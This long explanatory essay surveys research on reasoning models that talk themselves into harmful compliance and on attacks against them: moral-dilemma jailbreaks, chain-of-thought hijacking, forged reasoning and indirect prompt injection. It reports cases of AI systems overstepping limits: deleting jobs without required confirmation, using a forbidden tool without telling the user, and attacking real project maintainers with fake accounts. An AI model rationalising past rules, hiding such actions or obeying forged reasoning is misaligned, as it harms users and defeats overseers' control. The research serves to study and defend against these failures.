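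Another way is to leave out the most harmful part of the answer. If the harm is 50 times the benefit and *p* is 0.2, a full answer is a bad idea. But if dropping one detail removes 95% of the harm and only 20% of the benefit, the ratio falls to 2.5/0.8, or about 3.1. This is below the limit of 4, so the shortened answer is worth giving. OpenAI's training for GPT-5 is similar, since it rewards the model for whatever safe help it can give.

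Anthropic drew a line of this kind for Opus 5. The model will look for security flaws in source code for any user, but it won't look for them in compiled programs, because attackers do that more often. Defenders usually have a program's source code, so the restriction affects them less. An attacker may still be able to collect withheld details separately. Hephaestus, a hacking toolkit that Talos examined, divides an attack among more than a dozen AI agents, each with a task too small to look suspicious. Its instructions also favour neutral verbs over aggressive ones, much like the rewrites in *Intent Laundering*.

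For the most dangerous requests, a developer can make the model refuse everybody. If the harm would be a million times the benefit, complying is a mistake even when only one sender in a million is malicious. No pretext can then change the right answer, and what remains is the ordinary problem of training the model to refuse whatever the excuse. This policy denies help to some honest specialists, but for some requests there are hardly any. Few people have a good reason to want a finished plan for an attack on a real place, so GAO's results are hard to excuse as a case of missing information. That excuse may be more reasonable for the smaller questions that led up to those plans.

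### Long conversations

A longer conversation gives the model more evidence about what the user wants, but it also gives the attacker more attempts and more earlier answers to build on. The attacker can repeat excuses or develop a moral argument over several turns. The moral argument targets the model's reasoning more directly.

According to Brinsa, OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the tests and found three that fell short of its current policy. That is a failure rate of 0.9%. If responses failed independently at that rate, someone who received 325 of them would have a 95% chance of getting at least one that failed. A provider that scores each response separately could therefore report a low failure rate for a conversation that ends with a usable plan.

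In one conversation in the Talos logs, a user said he wanted to test his home network's defences against a flood of traffic, and the model built him a tool to do it. His later questions made it increasingly clear that he was using other people's devices, apparently nearly 2,000 Android TVs. The model began to object, and kept objecting despite his repeated assurances that the devices were his own. This made the rest of the project harder for him, but he already had a working version of the tool.

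Attackers can avoid this by withholding the full context from the model. Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, describes the two main ways. Some attackers spread the work over many sessions and files, much like the mosaic prompts that Glukhov and colleagues describe. Others write a blanket authorisation into the memory that a coding tool loads at the start of every session. One fraud operator wrote in this memory file that all targets were "pre-approved". The operator had to make the false claim only once, and each new session then began as if it had already been accepted.

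Developers have started to test for this more seriously. In February 2026, Anthropic ran separate evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6 on requests with ambiguous context and on multi-turn conversations. It added several more complex safety tests for that model because scores on the older ones were close to the maximum. A model that does very well on single, plainly harmful requests can still fail often when the context is ambiguous or the conversation runs over several turns.

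The July results for Opus 5 suggest slow progress. Anthropic reports that the model cooperated with misuse less than any other it tested in its automated behavioural audit, but in multi-turn conversations it performed about as well as Opus 4.8. Some answers aimed at reducing harm to the user were longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests in both single messages and longer conversations. Anthropic includes such instructions in its own chat product, but developers who build on the model without them don't get that benefit.

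## How a reasoning model argues itself into compliance

A reasoning model can invent an excuse for a harmful request when the user gives none. *Self-Jailbreaking*, an October 2025 paper by Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach of Brown University, describes how this happens. In one example, a user asks for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop and gives no reason. The model writes in its chain of thought that the request is a problem, then assumes that the user is a security professional testing the shop's defences, and helps.

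Rationalisation is reasoning that gives a justification for complying with a request the model has recognised, or could recognise, as harmful. Self-jailbreaking is rationalisation that the user did nothing to prompt.

### What reasoning training does to refusals

Yong and Bach tested nine open reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without adding a jailbreak. Developers had made these models by training existing ones further, mostly on mathematics, science or code. Some had learned by imitating worked solutions, some by reinforcement learning, and one by both.

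GPT-5 graded each final answer from 1 to 5 without seeing the chain of thought, and any grade above 1 counted as harmful. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, while their reasoning versions did so for 60% to 95%.

The s1.1 models, which are built on Qwen, learned to reason from only 1,000 examples, and that was enough for them to argue themselves into compliance. Yong and Bach searched those examples for phrases that often appear in the models' excuses, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none. The models evidently didn't copy their excuses from the training data.

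GPT-5 also searched the chains of thought for self-jailbreaking. To check its accuracy, the researchers labelled 250 chains by hand, nearly 8,300 sentences in total. Of the chains GPT-5 flagged, 93.9% contained self-jailbreaking, and it found 93.0% of the chains that did. GPT-5 found self-jailbreaking in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. For a model that complied with 80% of the requests, that would be 16% to 48% of all requests. In the other harmful answers, the model helped without inventing an excuse, so the training must also weaken refusals in some other way.

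The threshold is low, since a grade of 2 can mean a mostly unhelpful answer with one real detail. But that can't explain the whole result. Yong and Bach looked most closely at self-jailbreaking cases from the 7-billion-parameter model s1.1-7B, and about 90% of those answers got a 3, which means an accurate outline with some specifics.

The effect of the limit on reasoning is harder to judge. The researchers limited the chain of thought to 500 tokens, or a few hundred words, in the safety tests, but allowed up to 8,000 tokens when they tested their own models on mathematics and science. With more room, a model might reconsider and refuse, or it might find more excuses to comply.

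### Recognising the harm and helping anyway

Researchers already knew that training on harmless data can weaken refusals. The reasoning models could still identify most harmful requests, which doesn't fit well with the usual explanation that the new training makes a model forget its safety training. When Yong and Bach asked them only to classify the StrongREJECT requests as safe or unsafe, the models labeled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the model also wrote in its chain of thought that the request was harmful or illegal.

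Both figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Every request in the classification test was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. GPT-5 was also instructed to detect self-jailbreaking by looking for cases where the model "clearly understands" the harm and rationalises helping anyway, so a high share of such cases partly follows from the definition. The chains of thought are more convincing evidence that the model still recognises harm, because they show it writing that something is illegal and then looking for a reason to help.

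In Wei and colleagues' scheme, a model arguing itself into compliance looks more like competing objectives than mismatched generalisation. Unlike in a deliberate jailbreak, though, nobody wrote the request to force a choice between helping and refusing. The pressure to help came from the model's training.

### What changes inside the model

Yong and Bach propose that reasoning training makes the model more compliant in general, and that its excuses then make a particular request seem less harmful to it. They looked for both effects in the activations of s1.1-7B using a difference of means, the method Arditi and colleagues used to find the refusal direction.

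To find a compliance direction, the researchers took 100 questions of a kind that models often refuse by mistake, such as how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a program). They told the original Qwen model either to help with everything or to refuse everything, kept the responses that followed the instruction, and compared the activations. To find a perceived-harmfulness direction, they asked the model to classify the questions and told it to call either all of them harmful or all of them harmless.

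They could then score a chain of thought after each sentence. At each layer, the score is

⟨*h*, *v*⟩ / ‖*V*‖

where *h* is the activation at the sentence's last token, *v* is the direction at that layer, and ‖*V*‖ is the combined length of the directions at all layers. For a model with a single layer, *h* = (3, 4) and *v* = (2, 0), the score is 6/2, or 3. A higher score means that the activation extends further along the direction.

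s1.1-7B had a strongly positive compliance score by the end of the user's request, before it had written any reasoning, while the original Qwen model had a strongly negative one.

The researchers then traced s1.1-7B's reasoning on a request for help with a website promoting racial hatred. The model first broke the task into parts, then noted that such a site might be illegal and suggested a mock site for educational purposes instead. A few sentences later it wrote "Maybe the user is just curious or maybe it's for a story", then brought up a hypothetical student researching extremism. Perceived harmfulness tended to fall at these sentences while compliance rose. The model finally outlined how to build the site and added some warnings.

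To isolate the effect of the excuses, Yong and Bach stopped the model at a self-jailbreaking sentence and had it rewrite that sentence until GPT-5 no longer saw an excuse in it. Everything before the sentence stayed the same. These are the average changes in score for 102 hand-labelled cases:

| Sentence | Compliance | Perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten sentence | −0.2 | +0.1 |

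This is good evidence that the excuses change the model's internal state. The comparison covers activations, not answers, so it doesn't show how often the rewritten sentence would have led to a refusal. A sentence about a student is also less alarming than one about a crime, so the drop may partly reflect the sentence's subject rather than a new judgement of the request.

The next experiment did look at answers. Just after an excuse, the researchers began adding a multiple of the perceived-harmfulness direction to the activations:

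*h* → *h* + α*v*

In the single-layer example, α = 0.5 turns (3, 4) into (4, 4) and raises the score from 3 to 4. The larger α was, the more often s1.1-7B refused. In the website example, the model went on to write that the user might be planning something illegal, and refused.

Pushing the model away from compliance also produced refusals, but the compliance direction differs from the perceived-harmfulness direction, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. When the researchers asked the model whether a harmful request could cause harm, pushing the model away from compliance made it decline to answer, while lowering perceived harmfulness made it answer that the request was safe.

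The changes in perceived harmfulness are more trustworthy than the absolute scores. Yong and Bach computed the harmfulness direction once from the tokens of the model's responses and once from the tokens of the prompts. Before s1.1-7B started reasoning, the harmful requests seemed to register as safe with the response-based direction and unsafe with the prompt-based one. Both versions showed a similar drop in perceived harmfulness when the model made excuses.

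### Whether the reasoning decides the answer

If s1.1-7B is already likely to comply before it starts writing, its excuses might come after the decision instead of causing it. The steering experiment can't rule this out, because a strong enough push towards seeing harm could produce a refusal whether or not the excuses cause compliance.

*Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, July 2025) addresses a closely related question. Arditi had earlier helped to find the refusal direction. The paper studies a small Llama model that learned to reason by training on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model (a method called distillation). The Llama model is also one of the nine in which Yong and Bach found self-jailbreaking.

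The researchers sorted the model's responses to harmful requests into refusals and compliant answers. They could predict whether the model would refuse better from activations in the first 150 tokens of the chain of thought than from activations at the end of the prompt. They subtracted the average activation for compliance from the average for refusal and called the result the "caution" direction, because activations lined up with it when the model wrote about legal or ethical risks.

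They removed this direction on requests that the model had refused, and added it on requests that the model had answered. An automatic grader scored the final answers from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a specific and convincing harmful answer:

| Intervention | Score before | Changing all activations | Changing only those in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing caution | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
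| Adding caution | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The zero is slightly misleading, because the researchers had picked requests that the model happened to refuse. When they sampled five new responses to each, the average was 0.14, still far below 0.78. Removing a direction computed from the end of the prompt had almost no effect.

Changing only the reasoning was therefore nearly as effective as changing everything. But it changes both the words of the chain of thought and the activations behind them, and either could affect the answer.

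A later version of the paper, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, includes a test that does not alter the activations. The researchers gave four open reasoning models 1,946 requests, some clearly harmful and others borderline. For each request they sampled five chains of thought, and for each chain five answers. If the chain had no influence, answers from the same chain would vary as much as answers to the same request from different chains. In all four models, answers from the same chain varied much less. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the chain almost completely determined the answer.

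In a complete chain of thought, the model often ends by saying what it will do, so it's not surprising that its answer matches. To find where the outcome was settled, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut chains off after each sentence and let the model continue ten times from every cut. They used 32 requests per model for which different chains had led to opposite outcomes. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its safety policies, the outcome became settled gradually. In the distilled Llama model, it was often settled after the first sentence.

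One of these requests was about how to commit identity theft. The answers scored 0.98 on average when the chain began with the model saying it was trying to figure out how someone might do this, and 0.00 when it began with the model saying that someone was asking. Perhaps the first opening leads the model to treat the crime as its own problem to solve, like one in mathematics, while the second mentions a user whose request it could refuse. The chain about the hate website also began with the model saying it needed to figure out how to do the task. But the pattern isn't reliable, since the answers after another "trying to figure out" opening to the identity theft request scored only 0.18.

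In cases like these, an excuse halfway through the chain of thought probably comes too late to make much difference. But the researchers chose requests that the model could easily have either refused or complied with, so we can't assume the first sentence matters as much for other requests.

Evidence also suggests that the written reasoning itself affects compliance. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested the same distilled Llama model on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. The model's original chain of thought could counteract a push on its activations towards compliance, but when the model was allowed to write a new chain under the same push, it complied with 94% of the requests. Yong and Bach also copied excuses written by s1.1-7B into the harmful requests, where they worked much like a user's pretexts and could get the original Qwen model and models from other families to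 comply.

But an excuse doesn't always lead to compliance. After Yong and Bach made s1.1-7B safer by adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to its training data, about 37% of its safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking. So although the chain of thought clearly influences the answer, the presence of an excuse doesn't prove that the excuse changed it.

### Kinds of rationalisation

Yong and Bach divide self-jailbreaking into six types, including assuming that the user means well, treating the request as hypothetical, and speculating that the law might allow it. All six raised compliance and lowered perceived harmfulness in s1.1-7B. The drop in perceived harmfulness ranged from 1.9 for speculating about the law to 4.1 for assuming good intentions.

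Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HarmThoughts*, divided up the whole chain of thought in a similar way. They collected 1,018 chains from four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and gave each of the 56,931 sentences one of 16 labels. Five of the labels describe ways of getting past a safety rule or justifying help. The examples below are invented, and return to the homework assistant and Friday's quiz:

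| Label | What the model does | Example | Share of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent rationalisation | Gives the user an innocent motive | The pupil probably wants to check finished work | 1.4% |
| Performative safety | Adds a warning but helps anyway | I'll say that cheating is wrong and then list the answers | 1.2% |
| Constraint reframing | Argues that the rule doesn't apply | This is only a discussion of how quizzes work | 1.2% |
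| Persona adoption | Takes on a role without the rule | An older brother would just tell them | 0.7% |
| Refusal suppression | Admits that it should refuse, then carries on | I shouldn't share these, but I'll continue | 0.5% |

Together these excuses make up about 5% of the sentences, or nearly three in an average chain of 56. About 60% plan or carry out the harmful task. An excuse takes only one sentence, so it can matter despite its small share of the text.

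A more informative result is that in about 70% of the HarmThoughts chains where the model started on the harmful task, the five sentences before that point contained neither an excuse nor any concern about safety. Like the 20% to 60% range in *Self-Jailbreaking*, this suggests that rationalisation explains only some of the failures. The two results are not directly comparable, because an excuse can appear more than five sentences earlier, and because some of the HarmThoughts requests came with a jailbreak, and a model that adopts a persona on the user's instructions is not jailbreaking itself.

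The collection includes only chains that an earlier project had judged harmful or partly harmful, so it can't show how often a model makes an excuse and then refuses. Some labels also depend on what the model does next, which makes them less useful for explaining a failure than for describing it. For example, a sentence saying that an activity is illegal counts as acknowledging a risk if the model then refuses, but as performative safety if the model then helps.

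The labelling is reasonably good but not perfect. Human annotators agreed well on a sample of 691 sentences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the full set using human-labelled sentences as examples. Kakkar and colleagues acknowledge that some neighbouring categories are hard to tell apart, so a difference as small as the one between 1.2% and 1.4% may not be meaningful.

### When a trained habit conflicts with a rule

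A model can also learn to make excuses when reinforcement learning rewards behavior that conflicts with its instructions. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, rewarded an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for complying with harmful requests. They then gave it written principles to follow, which included considering the user's intent and the risks of answering. As training went on, the model followed the principles less and produced more motivated reasoning, which starts from a desired conclusion and looks for support. In one case it argued that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry and so raising awareness of racism.

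The same thing happened with subjects unrelated to harm. Howe and Carroll trained models to prefer a smaller payment now over a larger one later, then instructed them to prefer the later one. They also tried the reverse, and repeated the experiment with safe and risky choices. In every case the model increasingly justified doing what it had been rewarded for. The excuses therefore seem to come from the conflict between training and instructions, not from anything special about harmful requests.

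Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. A chain of thought is unfaithful if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Motivated reasoning can still be faithful, because the chain can be an accurate record of a process that was biased from the start. So even when the reasoning does influence the answer, the model may not have considered the question fairly.

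The researchers used a single small model and ran each experiment once. Every training example rewarded the behaviour that the principles later forbade, which a real developer would be unlikely to do. In the experiments about payments and risk, the prompt also asked the model for its preferred answer before it worked through the principles, which encourages it to justify that answer. When the researchers removed this step, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly.

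These experiments don't directly explain self-jailbreaking, because training on mathematics doesn't reward harmful answers. But it does reward finding a way to finish the task, so a model might learn to interpret ambiguous problems in ways that make them solvable. It might then interpret harmful requests in ways that make them answerable. That would fit the results from s1.1-7B, though neither paper tests it.

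### From words to actions

Most of these experiments used open models with no more than 32 billion parameters, many of which had no safety training for their reasoning. The leading commercial models are far more capable and have had much more safety training. The evidence that they rationalise too comes mainly from individual cases.

Anthropic gives an example in its system card for Claude Opus 5. It comes from an automated audit, in which another model puts Opus 5 into difficult situations, not from a customer's work. The user had asked Opus 5 to "clean up the batch". When the session resumed, a system message said that deleting data required the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn. In its reasoning, Opus 5 mentioned this message and noted that the user's request came from the previous turn. It then argued that this was still the same conversation and that the request had been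 explicit, concluding, "That IS the authorization for this exact action". It deleted all 120 jobs without asking the user.

Nobody had argued with the model or given it a false pretext. The case shows that a leading model can refer to a clear rule, find a reading that lets it proceed, and act on that reading. This is closest to what Kakkar and colleagues call constraint reframing. Opus 5's failure was that it didn't check whether the user wanted the jobs deleted, which they may well have, rather than that it helped with something it recognised as malicious. We also can't tell from one transcript whether its argument led to the deletion or whether it would have gone ahead anyway.

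Anthropic found a second case while monitoring its internal use of a nearly final version of Opus 5. The model was told not to fetch web pages with curl, a command-line program. It first called the rule "unambiguous", then decided that this reading would be absurd, used curl, and didn't tell the user. When Anthropic used a tool to translate the model's activations into text, the output included the words "deceptive" and "dishonest". If the tool is right, the model still represented the problem internally after its reasoning had explained it away. Similarly, small models can call a request illegal and then help with it.

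Such behaviour seems rare. Attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. In the audit, Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8, but took reckless actions much less often. Anthropic also found cases during training where the model rationalised its way around a constraint "on narrow semantic grounds", but does not say how often this happened.

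In the most serious case, in July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses on its general releases were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, AISI (2026) reports, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

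AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

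This resembles the gap between judgement and behaviour that Yong and Bach found, but in a far more capable model that was taking actions. It is also better evidence of rationalisation than the Opus 5 deletion, because the researchers could compare the model's reasoning during the task with its answer to a separate question. Mythos 5 could say that real people were involved when asked, which suggests that its behaviour during the task wasn't due to an inability to tell.

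However, the direct question may have prompted the model to consider something it had overlooked while concentrating on the task. In that case, it failed to use what it knew, which is different from knowing that an attack is harmful and constructing an excuse. The belief that the targets were simulated was also not absurd, since the network in the original test really was simulated. Poor reasons for a belief can indicate carelessness as well as motivated reasoning. Either way, the maintainer would have faced the same attack. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

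## How attackers turn a model's reasoning against it

Attackers can exploit a model's reasoning by giving it a moral dilemma to weigh, having it reason about something harmless for so long that the harmful request loses its influence, or writing text that the model treats as its own chain of thought. Of these methods, only the moral dilemma is an argument in the ordinary sense.

### Moral dilemmas

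In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, Chua, Thai and colleagues tested moral argument with an automated attack called TRIAL. The paper first appeared in September 2025, and the final version was published in July 2026 at ACL, a major conference on language processing. The attack describes a situation in which refusing would lead to something much worse than helping. If the model agrees that helping is the lesser evil, the attacker builds on that answer and asks for practical details.

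In a mild version, a pupil tells the homework assistant that a classmate will lose her scholarship, and her family will lose their home, if she fails Friday's quiz. The assistant agrees that leaking a few answers would be less bad than that, and the pupil then asks for the answers.

The researchers used the language model GLM-4-Plus as the attacker and gave it up to six turns per conversation. They tried 100 harmful requests on eight models and compared TRIAL with eight other attacks, which included optimised strings of symbols, disguised wording, nested fiction and gradual escalation:

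| Model | TRIAL | Best of the other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Plus | 87% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 49% |
| Vicuna 13B | 52% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 63% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14% | 37% |

TRIAL had the highest success rate against four of the eight models. It beat, among others, a persuasion method that puts a logical argument into a single message. That method succeeded at most 16% of the time against any model, and at most 3% against six of them. A good argument evidently isn't enough, at least when the attacker has only one message.

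A model must be able to weigh one harm against another to be useful. Chua and colleagues mention philosophy students and doctors, who both ask about cases where every option hurts somebody. A model that helps with these cases can't refuse whenever an option involves harm, because the right option is sometimes a harmful one. But the attacker supplies the facts of the case and can always make the alternative worse. The better the model is at reasoning from those facts, the more reliably it reaches the conclusion the attacker planned.

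A careful model could still detect gaps in the argument. The assistant has no evidence that the classmate exists, and agreeing that an act would be justified doesn't commit anyone to giving instructions for it. A philosophy tutor can agree that a starving man may steal a loaf of bread without explaining how to get past the bakery's alarm. Chua and colleagues make a similar distinction between discussing an ethical question and giving practical help, and propose a training method based on it.

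The researchers also wrote dilemmas for four ethical theories, which judge acts by their consequences, by duties, by the character they show, or by care for others. The choice of theory made little difference. Success rates ranged from 76% to 79% against DeepSeek-V3, 58% to 70% against Llama, and 46% to 61% against GPT-4o. Chua and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from moral reasoning in general.

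Alternatively, the attack may work by getting the model to commit itself, and the moral content may hardly matter. Commitment was also the most effective principle in the persuasion study by Meincke and colleagues. The closest test is a comparison with FITD ("foot in the door"), a rival attack that moves from mild requests to harmful ones without a dilemma. TRIAL did better than FITD against seven of the eight models, so the dilemma probably adds something, though the two attacks differ in other ways. The exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where FITD succeeded 29% of the time and TRIAL 14%.

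Most of these eight are ordinary chat models, so the reasoning the attack exploits is in their replies to the attacker. Chua and colleagues also tried TRIAL on three open reasoning models, using 100 requests from StrongREJECT. It succeeded 6% of the time against Kimi K2 Thinking, 32% against DeepSeek-R1 and 46% against Qwen3-32B. On the same requests, its success rate against two ordinary models was 66% for Llama 3.1 8B and 44% for Mistral 7B. These results don't suggest that reasoning models are especially easy to argue with, but the reasoning models are also much larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Telling the two small models to think step by step raised Llama's rate to 73% and lowered Mistral's to 36%, but with only 100 requests, both changes could easily be due to chance.

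TRIAL's exact success rates deserve some caution because they seem to vary a lot between runs or settings. Against GPT-4o, TRIAL succeeded 46% of the time in the main test but 86% of the time on HarmBench, which has different requests and a different judge. Against Llama, it succeeded on 70 of the 100 requests in the main test. The researchers reused 50 of those requests in a separate test of defences, where TRIAL succeeded against the undefended Llama model on 18 of them (36%). The two Llama results must come from different runs or settings, because even if TRIAL had succeeded on all the other 50 requests, the total would be only 68.

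In that test of defences, LlamaGuard3, an external classifier, cut TRIAL's success rate from 76% to 16% against DeepSeek-V3 and from 56% to 36% against GPT-4o. A classifier only labels the text, so the attacker can't get it to commit to a position and then build on that.

Chua and colleagues also examined the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Harmful dilemmas produced a strong signal along the refusal direction in the early layers, but the signal dropped in the middle layers. The researchers infer that the models detect the harm and that ethical reasoning then suppresses the signal. However, harmless dilemmas produced much the same pattern, so the early signal may be a response to alarming language rather than to harm.

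During successful attacks, a strong refusal signal also returned in the last layer, yet the models still gave harmful answers. The researchers say this is because the next token is already determined by then. But a model computes its next-token probabilities from the last layer, so this explanation is at best incomplete.

### Drowning out the request

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* reports higher success rates for an attack that contains no argument at all. The attacker has the model work through a long, harmless puzzle, often for more than five minutes, and attaches the harmful request to the end. The researchers compared this with three earlier attacks on reasoning models, using 100 requests from HarmBench:

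| Model | Hijacking | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 100% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% | 22% |

The attack also succeeded every time against four other models, including Kimi K2 Thinking. TRIAL had succeeded against that model only 6% of the time. The two studies used different requests and judges, but the gap is so large that a model can probably resist moral argument well and still be very vulnerable to hijacking.

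The researchers call their explanation refusal dilution. They measure the strength of a model's refusal signal with what they call the refusal component,

*R* = ⟨*h*, *v*⟩

where *h* is the activation at the last token of the input and *v* is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. *R* is the projection of the activation onto the refusal direction, the same quantity that Arditi and colleagues set to zero to remove refusals.

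Each activation depends on earlier tokens through attention, which takes a weighted average of information from them, with weights that add up to 1. According to the researchers, tokens that express harmful intent raise *R* and harmless tokens lower it. As a simple illustration, suppose that a request has 20 tokens that each contribute 1, that harmless tokens contribute 0, and that the model attends to every token equally. After *n* tokens of harmless reasoning,

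*R* = 20/(20 + *n*)

*R* is 1 with no reasoning, and it falls to about 0.02 after 1,000 tokens and about 0.0004 after 47,000. The decline should be less steep in real models because they attend to some tokens far more than others.

To measure it, the researchers put the same puzzle before harmful and harmless requests to Qwen3-14B. They cut off the model's reasoning about the puzzle at six lengths, from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning got longer, *R* fell for harmful requests, mainly in the later layers, but hardly changed for harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern. Since both kinds of request came after the same puzzle, the puzzle alone can't explain the drop.

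They also compared how much of the model's attention went to the harmful request and how much went to the puzzle's text in the prompt. As the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, the request's share fell relative to the puzzle's. Dilution alone wouldn't cause this, because extra reasoning that drew attention proportionally from all earlier text would leave the ratio unchanged. The model's attention seems to move towards the puzzle it is working on.

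The researchers then disabled some of the attention heads (the parts of the model that compute these weights) where this shift was strongest. This lowered *R* more than disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did. That is good evidence that these heads contribute to the refusal signal, though the experiment did not measure how often the model refused.

*R* is also an incomplete measure of refusal in reasoning models. Removing the refusal direction from Qwen3-14B raised its compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%. But Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing such a direction worked less reliably in four open reasoning models than in models without reasoning, and noticeably damaged the reasoning models' general abilities. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, pushing on the activations reversed only 39% of refusals when the model's original chain of thought was kept. The words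 in the chain evidently affect refusal in ways that *R* doesn't capture.

### Whether length is what makes hijacking work

The success rates of 94% to 100% reflect more than the effect of long reasoning, because the attack also disguises the harmful request as part of the puzzle, and the attacking model revises its attempts after reading the target's answers. Both techniques also help attackers against models that don't reason.

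*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* tests the effect of reasoning length more cleanly on the open model s1-32B. The researchers gave the model 100 harmful requests without the puzzle. It complied with 27% when they cut its reasoning down to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned as usual, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer. These differences are much too large to be due to chance.

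But this doesn't test dilution by harmless text, because there was no puzzle to reason about and the extra reasoning was presumably about the request. Self-jailbreaking could explain the rise from 27% to 80% about as well as dilution does. Yong and Bach found made-up excuses for users in the reasoning of the s1.1 models, which are closely related to s1-32B, and a longer chain of thought leaves more room for such excuses.

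The researchers also ran the full attack on GPT-5 mini at three reasoning effort settings, with 50 requests at each. It succeeded on 36 requests (72%) at minimal effort, 38 (76%) at low effort and 34 (68%) at high effort, differences that could easily be chance. The researchers point out that the effort setting may not directly control the length of the reasoning. Even so, an attack that relied mainly on long reasoning should do much worse at minimal effort. This one didn't, so for GPT-5 mini the disguise may matter more than the length of the reasoning.

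Hijacking works by reducing the request's influence on the answer, not by persuading the model, so high success rates for this attack are only weak evidence that reasoning models are easier to argue with. They do show that a safety check at the start of a long chain of thought may not protect the answer at the end.

Before publishing, the researchers told OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI about the attack, and several of the companies began evaluating fixes. All four have since replaced the models in the table with newer ones. The paper's latest revision, from 2026, still covers only models from 2025, so its rates may not apply to Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. TRIAL's rates may not apply either, because it was tested on models from 2025 or earlier.

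### Forged reasoning

An attacker can also write text that resembles the model's own chain of thought and put it in a user message or a web page. Ye and colleagues call this CoT Forgery. The forged text ends with the conclusion that the request is allowed, and the model tends to act on that conclusion as if it were its own.

The researchers tested six OpenAI models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini, and the nano, mini and full versions of GPT-5. On StrongREJECT, plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded 0% to 4% of the time. Forged reasoning succeeded about 60% of the time on average, with rates above 80% against the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and from 17% to 52% against the GPT-5 models.

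Forged reasoning also worked for indirect prompt injection. Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a web page that contained a planted command to upload a file of secrets. Without forged reasoning, the command succeeded 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% against the other models. Adding it raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% for every model.

The quality of the argument made almost no difference. The attack succeeded 63% of the time when the forged text gave a plausible reason for helping, and 60% of the time when it gave an absurd one, such as the colour of the user's shirt. A person convinced by the argument would presumably care what the reason was. In their write-up of the paper, Ye and colleagues add that most jailbreaks work less well for more extreme requests because the model resists more strongly, while this one worked regardless of how extreme the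 request was.

Style mattered much more. When the researchers had another model rephrase each forgery to keep its argument but remove the wording typical of the target's reasoning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Replacing a single two-word phrase cut the success rate by 19%.

### How to measure whose text a model thinks it is reading

Ye and colleagues explain this with role confusion, a model's tendency to identify the source of text more by its style than by its role tags. To test this explanation, they needed to measure which role a model internally assigns to a token.

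They took ordinary text from the web and put identical copies of it inside the tags for five roles: system, user, chain of thought, assistant and tool. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to work out from a token's activation which tag surrounded it. The words were the same in every copy, so the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. For a token *t* with activation *h*, they define

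CoTness(*t*) = P(chain of thought | *h*)

which is the probability that the probe gives to the chain-of-thought role. Userness and Toolness are the corresponding probabilities for user text and for outside material such as web pages.

The researchers applied the probe to a gpt-oss-20b conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the model's answers. When they removed all the tags, the reasoning's CoTness was still 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning had a CoTness of 85% and a Userness of only 2%. The probe had learned only the effect of tags, yet it responded to the style of the text even when the tags contradicted it.

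The gardening result also held in 200 real conversations tested on four open models. When the researchers put users' messages inside the tags for outside material, the messages kept a Userness of 76% to 88%, and their Toolness never rose above 20%. A model can therefore internally represent a planted command as a user's command if it sounds like one, whatever its tag.

Forged reasoning had an average CoTness of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. Ye and colleagues think forgeries score higher because they contain more of the phrases typical of reasoning. After the rephrasing, the forged reasoning's CoTness fell to 29%.

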